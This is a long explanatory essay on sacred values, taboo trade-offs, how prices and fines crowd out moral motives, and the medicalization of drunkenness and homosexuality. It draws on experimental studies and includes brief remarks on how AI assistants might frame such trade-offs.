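When Robert saved Johnny after thinking for a long time about the money, people judged him much more harshly than when he did so at once. But his rating of 3.43 was below the middle of the scale, so they condemned him only in comparison with the Robert who decided quickly. In the tragic version, people thought better of him when he took a long time to decide, presumably because it showed that he took both boys seriously.

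The experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, because whenever Robert decided slowly, he also found the choice hard. Readers may have objected to his being tempted rather than to the time he took, and might have forgiven him if he had spent a week checking the accounts before approving the operation. The taboo story also doesn't mention what the equipment and the extra doctors would do for other patients. If they would save two other children, Robert faced a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one.

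An assistant that set out Johnny's case as a long list of costs and benefits might offend people in the same way, even if it recommended the transplant. But it might not, because an assistant doesn't control the hospital's money and people may judge software differently from an official.

### Peace deals with and without money

Experiments like these mostly used American students and invented stories. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people living with the dispute they were asked about. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

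All the participants opposed the compromises in the survey, but only some ruled them out no matter how much their people would benefit. The researchers call these participants moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and roughly 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a deal. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees, and there would be two states. The second version added a payment to Israel of $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, instead of the payment, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. That concession was meant to be purely symbolic, since Israel wouldn't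 take in refugees under any version.

The added incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who didn't hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but increased both among the absolutists. The symbolic concession made absolutists less angry, although they were no more confident that the deal would work. Among the students, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by 48%. For example, if half of them would have reacted that way to the basic deal, about a third would have with the concession. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by 75%.

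Some leaders talked the same way. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said in a 2006 interview that Israel should apologize for the events of 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return.

All the deals were hypothetical. The researchers assigned them at random, so the experiments are good evidence that the incentive caused the extra anger. They are weaker evidence that sacredness explains it, since absolutists may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as distrusting the United States more and suspecting a trick. The effect also appeared in some versions where the incentive was a life free of violence rather than cash. Scott Atran, in an article for the Library of Social Science (2018), says that incentives also backfired in his group's work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

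An offer can therefore calm one person and enrage another who holds the same position. If a council gave families a discount for accepting the cheap chicken, parents who merely disliked it might agree, while parents who think it is cruel might feel the council was trying to bribe them.

### Whether sacred values give way

Psychologists have also found signs that sacred values are less absolute than people claim. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) use "protected values" to mean values that people refuse to trade. They suspected that people often call a value absolute because they haven't thought of an exception. They interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 acts, such as felling an old forest, testing cosmetics on baby rabbits and taking organs from dying patients without consent. In 57% of answers, students said the act was unacceptable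 however great the benefits.

The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make each of these acts acceptable. They thought of such benefits for about half of the acts they had ruled out, but changed only 10% of their absolute answers. That figure may be too high, because the interviewer suggested that some answers were "not really protected values", which gave students a hint to back down. Someone may well accept that a cure for malaria would justify felling a forest and still keep the rule against it, because they don't expect anyone to face that choice.

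The kind of benefit made more difference. In a second experiment, 50 people recruited online marked what, if anything, would make similar acts acceptable. They accepted economic benefits in 11% of cases and saving a human life in 30%. This resembles the gap between taboo and tragic trade-offs. In later experiments, people were also less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge and needn't always prevent cost-effectiveness analysis. That seems fair for the students, since tuna fishing and cosmetics were probably central to few of their lives. The conclusion is harder to apply to the settlers, who would have had to leave their homes. But the settlers also softened when the other side gave up something sacred, so even very strong commitments can respond to the right kind of exchange.

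Leaders may also respond to conflicts between values. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) argues that a taboo on a weapon can stop constraining someone when it conflicts with another norm. His case is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, who proposed using chemical weapons.

### A different description of the same exchange

People will often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic, according to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003). Bill Clinton's administration, for example, angered the public by letting large campaign donors spend a night in the White House's Lincoln bedroom. The administration defended itself effectively by presenting such favours as something friends do for friends, according to *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012), which cites *Taboo trade-offs,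 relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (McGraw and Tetlock, 2005).

McGraw and colleagues tested the same idea on religious marketing. They asked 32 students how acceptable various plans would be for either a church or a credit union (a member-owned bank). Hiring consultants to rebrand the organization scored 5.53 for the credit union but 3.47 for the church. Free child care scored nearly the same for both. The team's later studies found that communal language made churches' and drug companies' commercial methods less distressing. But when people were alert to attempts at persuasion, this language worked less well and openly commercial explanations worked better. Johar (2005) had argued, in a comment on McGraw and Tetlock's work, that the results would depend on how people interpreted the other side's motives.

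A new description can reveal a real trade-off or hide one. If Robert explains that the $1,000,000 would buy a machine that saves two other children a year, he adds a fact that parents and doctors can check. The story about friends in the Lincoln bedroom adds no such fact and draws attention away from the donations. One way to tell which a description does is to ask whether people would still accept the exchange if they heard both descriptions together.

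Redescribing a trade-off can mislead people even when the new description is true. Almost any hospital spending might eventually save someone, so an administrator could describe funding a new car park as a tragic trade-off between lives. Officials can also avoid describing the trade-off at all. Fiske and Tetlock describe a safety agency that claims it would never put a price on life, although it accepts some deaths at work to spare businesses the cost of further rules. To check either claim, people need to know roughly how many lives the money would save.

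### Reasons to state the trade-off

The best reason for an adviser to state a trade-off is that a limited budget forces one anyway. Suppose a health authority has £12 million for two programmes. Cancer screening saves one life for every £100,000 it spends, and an air ambulance saves one for every £600,000. (These figures are invented.) If the authority avoids the comparison and divides the money equally, it saves 70 lives:

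£6m / £100,000 + £6m / £600,000 = 60 + 10 = 70

If it spends everything on screening, it saves 120:

£12m / £100,000 = 120

An equal split, which looks fair and offends nobody, therefore saves 50 fewer lives than spending the whole budget on screening. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a screening programme eventually runs out of people at high risk. But even if screening could use only £9 million, the authority would save 90 lives with that money and 5 with the remaining £3 million, still 25 more than with the equal split.

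The authority in this example compares lives with lives, so the trade-off is tragic rather than taboo, and nobody has to decide how much money a life is worth. Money is weighed directly against lives only when someone sets the size of the budget. If the council refuses the air ambulance another £600,000 and resurfaces a car park instead, it implicitly gives up about one life for the car park.

People have strong reasons to avoid such decisions. Fiske and Tetlock describe a 1994 simulation in which participants played drug regulators deciding whether to allow a banned drug that would save hundreds of people but kill 100 or 300 others through side effects. Participants who had to answer publicly for the decision were much keener to postpone it for a year or pass it to another agency, even though the researchers had told them that a safer drug was very unlikely to appear in that time. Delay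 increases the number of deaths if the drug would save more people than it killed.

Private buyers also pay more to avoid taboo trade-offs. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues found that people buying for weddings and funerals chose more expensive items, searched less for cheaper ones and were less willing to haggle. A grieving family might welcome an assistant that tactfully told them what a plainer coffin costs.

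### Reasons not to put a price on the value

Critics reply that a price can misrepresent what people care about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, quoted by Baron and Leshner, objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores the possibility that people value endangered species as "unique and irreplaceable higher goods". When a survey asks people to put a price on a forest, some refuse. Analysts call these refusals "protest responses" and treat them as a flaw in the survey. A single infinite value would make the average infinite, which is a practical problem for the analysts but doesn't show that the person was wrong to refuse.

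A price can also be irrelevant to a person's objection. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that protected values are rules about what people may do, not about the consequences. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. A parent who objects to buying cheap chicken regardless of the consequences won't be persuaded by a figure for the cost per bird spared.

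The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling make a broader case against pricing life, health and nature in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that the figures make political judgments look like neutral arithmetic. One of their targets is discounting, which gives future harms less weight than present ones. At 5% a year, a death fifty years from now counts as 1/1.05^50, or about 0.09, of a death today. Eleven deaths fifty years from now would therefore count slightly less than one today, and a reader who saw only the final total could not tell that the deaths had been weighted this way.

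The Israeli and Palestinian surveys support the further objection that putting a price on a value can insult the person who holds it. There is less evidence that reading about a price changes the value itself. In an experiment reported on a conference poster (Hagerty, 2018), people who had read about an arrangement that offset costs for organs later found an organ market more acceptable than people who had read about donation without money (4.34 against 3.75). The effect was barely significant (p = 0.046) and didn't extend to unrelated markets.

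Most of these objections are to converting a value into money, not to saying what money can buy. An adviser can tell the health authority that £600,000 would save six people through screening or one by air ambulance without putting a figure on the worth of a life. That comparison would still leave out some things that matter, such as whether islanders who depend on the air ambulance have another way to reach a hospital. But leaving a value out of the calculation doesn't protect it, because it then has no effect on the total.

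### Language models and trade-offs

In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respect cultural taboos that a harmless-looking question conceals. Models often failed to apply taboos that they could identify when asked directly. A model might similarly recognize that people object to selling organs but miss a less obvious taboo trade-off in a request about a hospital budget, though the study didn't test this.

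In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a theory of polite speech to measure how models balance competing aims. Politeness often requires a speaker to choose between being informative and being kind. The balance shifted most early in feedback training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. The original model and its training text had a more lasting effect than the feedback data or method. If the same is true of trade-offs between money and lives, a company may find it hard to change how its assistant balances the two by giving it a rulebook. But the comparison may not hold, because most people make polite trade-offs daily without thinking them shameful.

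An assistant might also change what a person is willing to give up without proposing a price. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a model whose instructions named no values and barred it from recommending an action. The conversation temporarily shifted their priorities from values concerning relations with others towards values concerning a person's own interests. A comparison group read fixed considerations written by AI models but couldn't reply.

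None of these three studies had a model weigh a life against money. Researchers could give assistants new versions of Robert's story and record whether they refuse, whether they ask what else the million dollars would buy, and whether their advice changes when the choice is between Johnny and a second child instead of Johnny and hospital equipment. They could also show the answers to users. Some assistants display their reasoning before they reply, and a user who sees an assistant weigh Johnny against new equipment may trust it less, even if it ends by recommending the transplant.

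## Experiments on prices, fines and market language

Offering blood donors £20 for a donation might change what they think they are doing, from helping a stranger to earning money. It probably wouldn't anger them, as offers of money angered some Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees, because donors don't usually regard their blood as sacred. Economists and psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether prices change how people see what they are doing. AI advisers mostly supply words and rarely set prices, so it also matters whether market language can have the same effect when no money changes hands.

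### Paid blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where blood banks bought much of their blood. He argued that payment undermines people's sense of civic duty and can make them less willing to give. He also thought payment made the blood less safe, because donors who needed the money had a reason to hide an illness.

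Most economists didn't believe the first claim. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both assumed that the effect of a price adds to the effect of altruism. On that assumption, a payment brings in people who want the money without driving anyone away.

Suppose 100 people give blood without payment, and offering £20 would attract 30 more. Arrow and Solow would expect 130 donors. If the payment also puts off 50 of the original 100, the total falls to 80, as Titmuss feared. If it puts off only 20, the total rises to 110. Economists call this loss of original donors crowding out, and it can happen even when total donations rise, as in the last case.

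### Fines for late parents

The best-known field study of crowding out, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

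The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published weekly counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled and stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended.

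People often cite this as proof that a price drives out a moral norm. Gneezy and Rustichini do offer that explanation. Parents may at first have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. Once staying late had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked without guilt, and when the price fell to zero they kept buying. (The money actually went to the centre's owner, so the teacher who stayed behind got nothing.)

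But Gneezy and Rustichini give equal space to a non-moral explanation. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Cancelling it didn't make the owner seem any stricter, so parents had no reason to hurry again. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation. If the second is right, parents learned how strict the owner was and needn't have changed their minds about whether lateness was a moral question.

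Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design over 18 weeks in ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. The fine therefore seems to have had less effect on conscientious parents than on those already taking advantage, which makes it harder to explain the result simply as money corrupting the dutiful.

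The effect may also depend on the setting. When legal scholars later described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them late less often, with very little sign that it weakened their social motives. Once the imaginary fine ended, their answers returned to their starting point. This is weaker evidence than the field studies, because people answering a survey may not know how they would behave when they were actually running late, but it is still a reason not to assume that the effect of the 10-shekel fine in Haifa holds everywhere.

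Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would work. In another of their experiments, people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing, while those promised 1 or 3 shekels did better. Evidently, a payment can weaken one motive and, if large enough, more than make up for the loss.

### Compensation for nuclear waste

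Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested Titmuss's idea in Switzerland, where the authorities were looking for somewhere to bury radioactive waste. In 1993 they asked residents near a proposed site whether they would accept it, and then whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament paid each member of the community a few thousand dollars a year in compensation.

Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports two surveys in which acceptance fell when residents were offered payment, from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents in one and from 41.0% to 27.4% among 206 in the other. The size of the payment made no difference. The same people were asked both with and without the offer, so at least 26 in every 100 in the first survey must have changed from yes to no after hearing about the money.

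The researchers favour the explanation that people who would have taken the waste as a civic duty didn't want to take it for pay. They found little evidence for two alternatives. Residents might have taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought, much as the Haifa parents may have learned something from the fine, but few respondents said so when asked. Others may have been holding out for more money, but almost nobody who had refused the offer accepted when the interviewers raised it.

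However, refusing the money in a survey cost the residents nothing. Some may have wanted to avoid looking greedy to an interviewer, and might have voted differently in private. It also isn't clear that those who refused had stopped seeing the matter as moral. They could equally have seen the payment as a bribe, which would have made the question more moral to them, as the money apparently did for the moral absolutists in the West Bank. The Haifa parents' increased lateness and the Swiss residents' refusals both count as crowding out, but the parents may have moralized the question less while the residents moralized it more.

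### The name of a game

The fine and the compensation changed both people's finances and how they might describe their choice. To separate these effects, researchers have kept the money the same and changed only the name of a game.

Experiments on market language often use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by not cooperating while the other does. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes an early study that found more cooperation when players thought the game represented "international negotiations" than when they thought it represented "economic bargaining".

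Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) told some players they were in the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", in one experiment with American students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors. The name affected players' choices much more than people who knew them had predicted, and the players' reputations for being cooperative or selfish didn't predict what they did. Among 48 players, the cooperation rate was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a literature review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023).

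Later experiments mostly found smaller effects from a game's name, which gives less reason to think an adviser's choice of words matters a great deal. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) compared a "Community Game" with a "Stock Market Game" among 448 people and found a gap of 18.5 points. The same review lists a gap of 10.7 points among 204 people, and one of 8.9 points in the other direction among 52. Studies that compared a suggestive name with a neutral one generally found no significant difference.

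Ellingsen's team also tested why the name matters. A player might care more about the other person in a "Community Game", or might simply expect the other person to cooperate. An invented example shows how the second could work. Suppose each player earns £4 if both cooperate and £1 if neither does, and if only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets £6. Suppose also that Anna would feel guilty about cheating a cooperative partner, so she values that £6 at only £3. If p is the probability that her partner cooperates, her expected returns are:

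Cooperate: 4p

Don't cooperate: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Anna does better by cooperating whenever p is above 0.5. If the name "Community" raises her estimate of p from 0.4 to 0.6, she switches to cooperating, even though she cares about her partner no more than before.

Ellingsen's team therefore removed the need to guess what others would do. In one version only one player had a choice to make, and in another the players moved in turn. The game's name made no difference in either version, which is what we would expect if it works by changing what people expect of each other. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that players contributed more to a shared fund when the game was called "Wall Street", but that this difference also disappeared after adjustment for players' beliefs about one another. So market language doesn't always make people less cooperative, and its effect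 may depend on how they think others will react to it.

The 2023 study complicates this a little. Its 188 participants in Zurich played in groups of four. Each player had 20 points, and every point put into a common fund became 1.6 points, shared equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 points for each point given. Over ten rounds, players contributed more when the game was called "Community" than when it was called "Wall Street". The name didn't affect how much they said they would give at each level of contribution by the others, which supports Ellingsen's explanation. But players' concern for others predicted their contributions best under "Community" and seemed to matter much less under "Wall Street". A market name may sometimes lead people to set aside their concern for others without reducing it, though this pattern comes from a fairly small sample.

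### A business decision or an ethical one

Of all the experiments on sanctions, those in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) are the closest to the question of categorization because, unlike the games above, they measured what kind of decision the players thought they were making.

In one experiment, participants played managers in a polluting industry whose companies had agreed to run equipment that cleans their emissions. Running the equipment cost money, so each manager could save some by quietly breaking the agreement. Some participants faced no penalty for doing so, while others faced a small chance of inspection and a modest fine.

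The weak penalty reduced cooperation and changed how the managers saw the choice. Those who faced the penalty were more likely to call the choice a business decision, while those who faced no penalty were more likely to call it an ethical one. In a further study, Tenbrunsel and Messick argued that people first take a penalty as a sign of what kind of decision they face, and then reason accordingly. People compare the fine with the savings only if they see the choice as a business decision, and in that case a larger fine produces more cooperation.

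This fits the Haifa results well and, unlike the Haifa study, includes evidence of the change in category. But the managers' businesses were imaginary, and people who had decided to break the agreement may have called it a business decision afterwards because that sounded better. Sanctions can also strengthen a norm. In later experiments on conservation, formal sanctions made people feel guiltier about failing to cooperate and more critical of others who failed. People can see a penalty as a sign that their community takes something seriously, though this may depend on the size of the penalty and who imposes it.

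### Rewards for blood donors

Titmuss's example of blood donation now looks much less convincing as a prediction about supply. *Will There Be Blood?* (Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, 2012) combined records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives with a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, more valuable rewards attracted more still, and the share of people who turned out to be ineligible to donate didn't rise. Some of the extra donors came from neighbouring drives that offered no reward. In a later trial by the same researchers, gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 raised donations. When the offer ended, donors went back to roughly what they had done before, unlike the Haifa parents.

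These are large studies of real donations, so they should count for more than surveys of what people say they would do. A smaller Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) did find that offering women about $7 to become donors made them considerably less willing, though it found no such effect in men. The effect disappeared when the women could give the money to charity.

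In the American trials, rewards may have put off some donors while attracting a larger number, as in the £20 example. A gift card also differs from a wage, and blood services usually present it as a thank-you. The Red Cross may have avoided crowding out partly by keeping the language of giving. An assistant helping a blood service plan its rewards could do the same, but the trials didn't compare wordings, so they can't show how much the language contributed.

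### Mice, markets and competition

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading itself makes people behave worse. Each participant in one group could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. About 46% took the money. In a second group, a seller responsible for a mouse could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. About 72% of these sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, as were about 76% in a larger market.

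The experiment used real mice, but its groups differed in more than whether they traded. Traders had repeated opportunities to make a deal, while people deciding alone chose once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) separated the effects of trading and repetition, and concluded that repetition, rather than the market, caused the decline in moral behaviour. That would matter for an assistant that answers the same school every week, but it gives no reason to think that prices in the answers would cause such a decline.

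A much larger project suggests that any general effect of competition is small. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs they received, and ran them with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour less moral by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person in a competitive condition would behave worse than a random person outside it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The results also varied between designs more than chance would explain, so a single striking experiment, such as the one with mice, is a poor guide to the results of others.

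### Whether the meaning of money can change

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks that prices can do damage even when behaviour improves. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), he argues that buying and selling a good can change its meaning. If a school pays children $2 for every book they read, they may read more books but learn to see reading as a chore they should be paid for. He separates this objection, which he calls corruption, from the complaint that markets are unfair to people with little money. He also distinguishes a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is only a price, and uses the Haifa study as an example of parents treating a fine as a fee.

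Sandel has also objected to letting companies buy the right to pollute, because he thinks it removes the stigma pollution deserves. Kim and Hirsch (2022) found some evidence that the form of such a policy matters. They randomly assigned negotiators to bargain over either a pollution tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, which limits total pollution and lets companies trade permits. Economic theory suggests that the two can work equivalently, but the negotiators agreed on more protective policies when they discussed a tax. This difference may have nothing to do with stigma. A tax directs attention to a price and a cap directs it to an amount of pollution, which may have affected how well negotiators could judge what counted as a strict policy.

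Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply to Sandel in *Markets without Limits* (2016). They argue that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. They accept that a payment can seem insulting, but say that its meaning depends on convention. Cash, for example, is a normal wedding present in some countries and a slightly rude one in others. Brennan and Jaworski think that people who find a life-saving market distasteful should change their attitude and allow the market.

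This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that money has a fixed meaning. It is less helpful to someone who has to act before the convention changes. A manager in Haifa who understood that the meaning of a fine was only a convention would still have had twice as many children to look after once closing time had passed. Sandel's argument also doesn't depend on money having a fixed meaning. He could accept that a community might learn to see paying children to read as respectable and still think that its children had lost something. Whether they had is a moral question that none of the experiments can answer.

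### From payments to wording

The Haifa, Swiss and blood-donor studies all involved a fine or a payment. An assistant that tells a school how much it would save by buying cheaper chicken doesn't fine or pay anyone, so those studies give little reason to think that cost-benefit wording by itself would change what the school sees as a moral question.

The naming experiments are a better comparison, and they suggest that the effect would often be small. In Ellingsen's experiment, the game's name made no difference to a player whose partner had no choice to make. A cook who plans the menu alone is in much the same position, since the cook doesn't have to guess what anyone else will choose. Wording could matter more if the council were asking parents to share a cost, such as through a voluntary contribution towards higher-welfare meat. If a letter called the contribution a price, each parent might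 expect the others to refuse to pay it.

But cooperating in a game isn't the same as seeing a question as moral, and the game's name could change one without changing the other. Practical arguments about hiring software slightly lowered people's moral conviction with no payment involved, which is better evidence on that point. Tenbrunsel and Messick found a change in whether people saw a decision as moral, but only with a penalty attached. An experiment could test the wording alone by giving managers the same scenario with no penalty and having an adviser describe the choice in terms of either costs or obligations.

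The studies of payments apply much more directly when an adviser recommends a payment. Suppose the school asks how to stop parents cancelling lunches at the last minute, after the cook has prepared the food. The adviser might well suggest a 50p charge, which is simple and sounds fair. The Haifa results give it good reason to warn the school that such a small charge could increase cancellations, and that removing it later might not bring them back down.

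## Histories of moral questions that became medical ones

In Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment, a small fine led managers to treat an ethical decision as a business one. Similarly, a diagnosis can turn a moral question into a medical one. If a man spends his wages on drink, his family may ask whether he is selfish, but once a doctor has called him an alcoholic, they may ask which treatment works.

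Sociologists call this change medicalization. Conrad (1992), in *Medicalization and Social Control*, describes it as a process in which people come to define and treat non-medical problems as medical ones, usually as illnesses or disorders. It can happen in the words people use, in how an organization handles a problem, or when a doctor sees a patient, and it can happen in one of these without the others. In the 1980s, for example, medical writers commonly described menopause as a medical condition, but a Canadian survey found that fairly few women took hormones for it. An AI assistant that tells a user he drinks to "self-medicate" medicalizes his drinking only in the words it uses.

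"Medicalization" can describe a good change or a bad one. *Understanding the agreements and controversies surrounding childhood psychopharmacology* reports discussions among experts who could agree that medicalizing childbirth was good where it saved lives, and that Soviet psychiatrists were wrong to diagnose political dissenters as mentally ill. They agreed less about cases in between. One of them, the psychiatrist John Sadler, wanted his profession to leave moral problems to schools, churches and courts.

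### Medicine after religion and law

The American sociologist Irving Zola gave an early and sweeping account of medicalization in lectures in Leiden. Zola (1972), in *The Medicalizing of Society*, argued that medicine was "nudging aside" religion and law as the institution that tells people how to live. In his account, medieval Europeans learned their duties from the church, and from about the seventeenth century they increasingly looked to the law. Two world wars then damaged the law's standing, as did trials in which men accused of genocide said they had obeyed orders. Doctors began to judge how people should live, appealing to health instead of virtue.

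Zola thought moral questions became medical ones because a complicated technological society left people reluctantly dependent on experts, not because doctors were ambitious. Habermas gave a similar explanation for why politics became technical. Zola admitted that he couldn't prove much of what he said, and his history covers a thousand years in a few pages.

Zola's more useful claim is that people never stopped treating illness as a moral matter. He asked forty students how they would explain their last illness or injury to a child under five. They told the child about a bad leg or a bad cold, the child asked what they had done wrong, and no student corrected the child. This is weak evidence, since "a bad leg" in English just means a sore one. But Zola also noticed that adults who give a scientific cause for their heart disease start talking about their own failings when someone asks why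 they fell ill and their neighbours didn't. A diagnosis may therefore change what people blame a patient for, from being weak to living badly or missing appointments.

### How drunkenness gained a diagnosis and an owner

Peter Conrad and Joseph Schneider described the process in more detail in *Deviance and Medicalization: From Badness to Sickness* (1980), proposing five stages. Williams and Gabe (2015) summarize the stages in *Peter Conrad*, as does Cohen (2010) in *Medicalization and "Disease Mongering"*. The table applies them to drunkenness in the United States.

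| Stage | What happens | Drunkenness |
|---|---|---|
| Deviance | People condemn the behaviour before any modern diagnosis exists | Colonial preachers call drunkenness a sin, and courts fine drunkards |
| Discovery | Someone proposes a medical explanation, usually in medical writing | The physician Benjamin Rush calls habitual drunkenness a disease in 1784 |
| Campaign | Interested groups, medical or not, press for the medical view | Alcoholics Anonymous starts in 1935, and researchers at Yale soon promote the disease idea |
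| Recognition | Official bodies accept the claim | The American Medical Association calls alcoholism an illness in 1956, and Congress creates a national institute on alcohol in 1970 |
| Institution | The diagnosis enters manuals, budgets and routine practice | Insurers pay for treatment, and employers run programmes for staff who drink |

The real history was messier. European writers had described something like addiction before Rush did. American doctors founded an association for the cure of "inebriety" in 1870 and ran asylums for it, but Prohibition then made alcohol mainly a matter for the police. The order of the stages can also change, so that a treatment helps to establish the diagnosis. *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* cites interviews by Schermer in which people reasoned that ADHD must be a disorder because there was medication for it.

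By the last stage a problem also has an owner, someone with the accepted right to define it and decide who should deal with it. Conrad compares child abuse, which American doctors took up as a medical problem, with the issue of wife-beating, which feminists took up, opening shelters. As a result, wife-beating was still usually explained politically, in terms of men's power over women. A medical explanation might have sent more couples to therapy and drawn attention away from that inequality. According to *From prohibition to conditional demedicalization*, calling a problem a disease determines which institutions have to respond and which are excused. An AI assistant does something similar on a small scale when it responds to a question about a violent husband by suggesting a therapist, a lawyer or a shelter.

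### The first drink and the hundredth

*An Artificial Appetite* describes how nineteenth-century reformers and physicians came to see habitual drunkenness as an illness. They thought alcohol turned a natural appetite into a compulsive one and destroyed the drinker's power to choose. Yet most of them were anxious about excusing the drinker completely, especially for the first drink, so in their view a drinker could be ill and still be at fault for having started.

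People still treat alcoholism as both a moral and a medical matter. Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members that they are powerless over alcohol, but also asks them to make a "searching and fearless moral inventory" and to make amends to people they have harmed. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld a small fine against a Texan, Leroy Powell, for public drunkenness, although a psychiatrist had testified that he was a chronic alcoholic. Twenty years later, the Court let the Veterans Administration refuse two recovering alcoholics more time to use their education benefits because the agency classed alcoholism not caused by mental illness as "willful misconduct."

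Schneider argues that the disease concept of alcoholism was more a social and political accomplishment than a scientific one. This seems right as an account of how the idea gained acceptance, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Conrad also says of medical knowledge in general that tracing how people came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true.

Medical treatment wasn't always the gentler option. Conrad cites a 1978 study of public drunkenness in which medical rescue units officially processed 77% of the people they dealt with, while the police processed only 14%. A policeman could tell a drunk man to go home. The figures show that the rescue units formally intervened more often, but they don't show that the units did more harm, since a bed in a detoxification unit may have been better for the man than a cold walk.

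### A diagnosis that psychiatrists withdrew

Homosexuality followed the same path at first. Churches condemned sex between men as a sin, and England made it a capital crime in 1533. In the nineteenth century some doctors and campaigners argued that same-sex desire was inborn, partly to protect people from punishment. In Conrad's summary, they reasoned that if homosexuality was hereditary, it wasn't a voluntary act.

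The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder in its first diagnostic manual, in 1952. People had expected the medical label to bring more merciful treatment, but by then doctors were also using it to justify trying to change patients, sometimes with electric shocks meant to put them off their own desires.

Psychiatrists had based their view that homosexuality was a mental illness mostly on patients, who had come to them because they were unhappy. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in treatment. Experts who read the men's personality tests couldn't reliably tell which group a man belonged to. From 1970, gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's meetings. In December 1973 its trustees voted to remove the diagnosis, and the following year its members upheld the decision by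 roughly 5,800 votes to 3,800.

The vote to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder was partly about what should count as a disorder, though opponents complained that scientists shouldn't settle facts by voting. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, reasoned that a mental disorder should regularly cause distress or impair a person's life, and that homosexuality did neither. The older diagnosis had also contained a value judgment, but fewer people noticed it.

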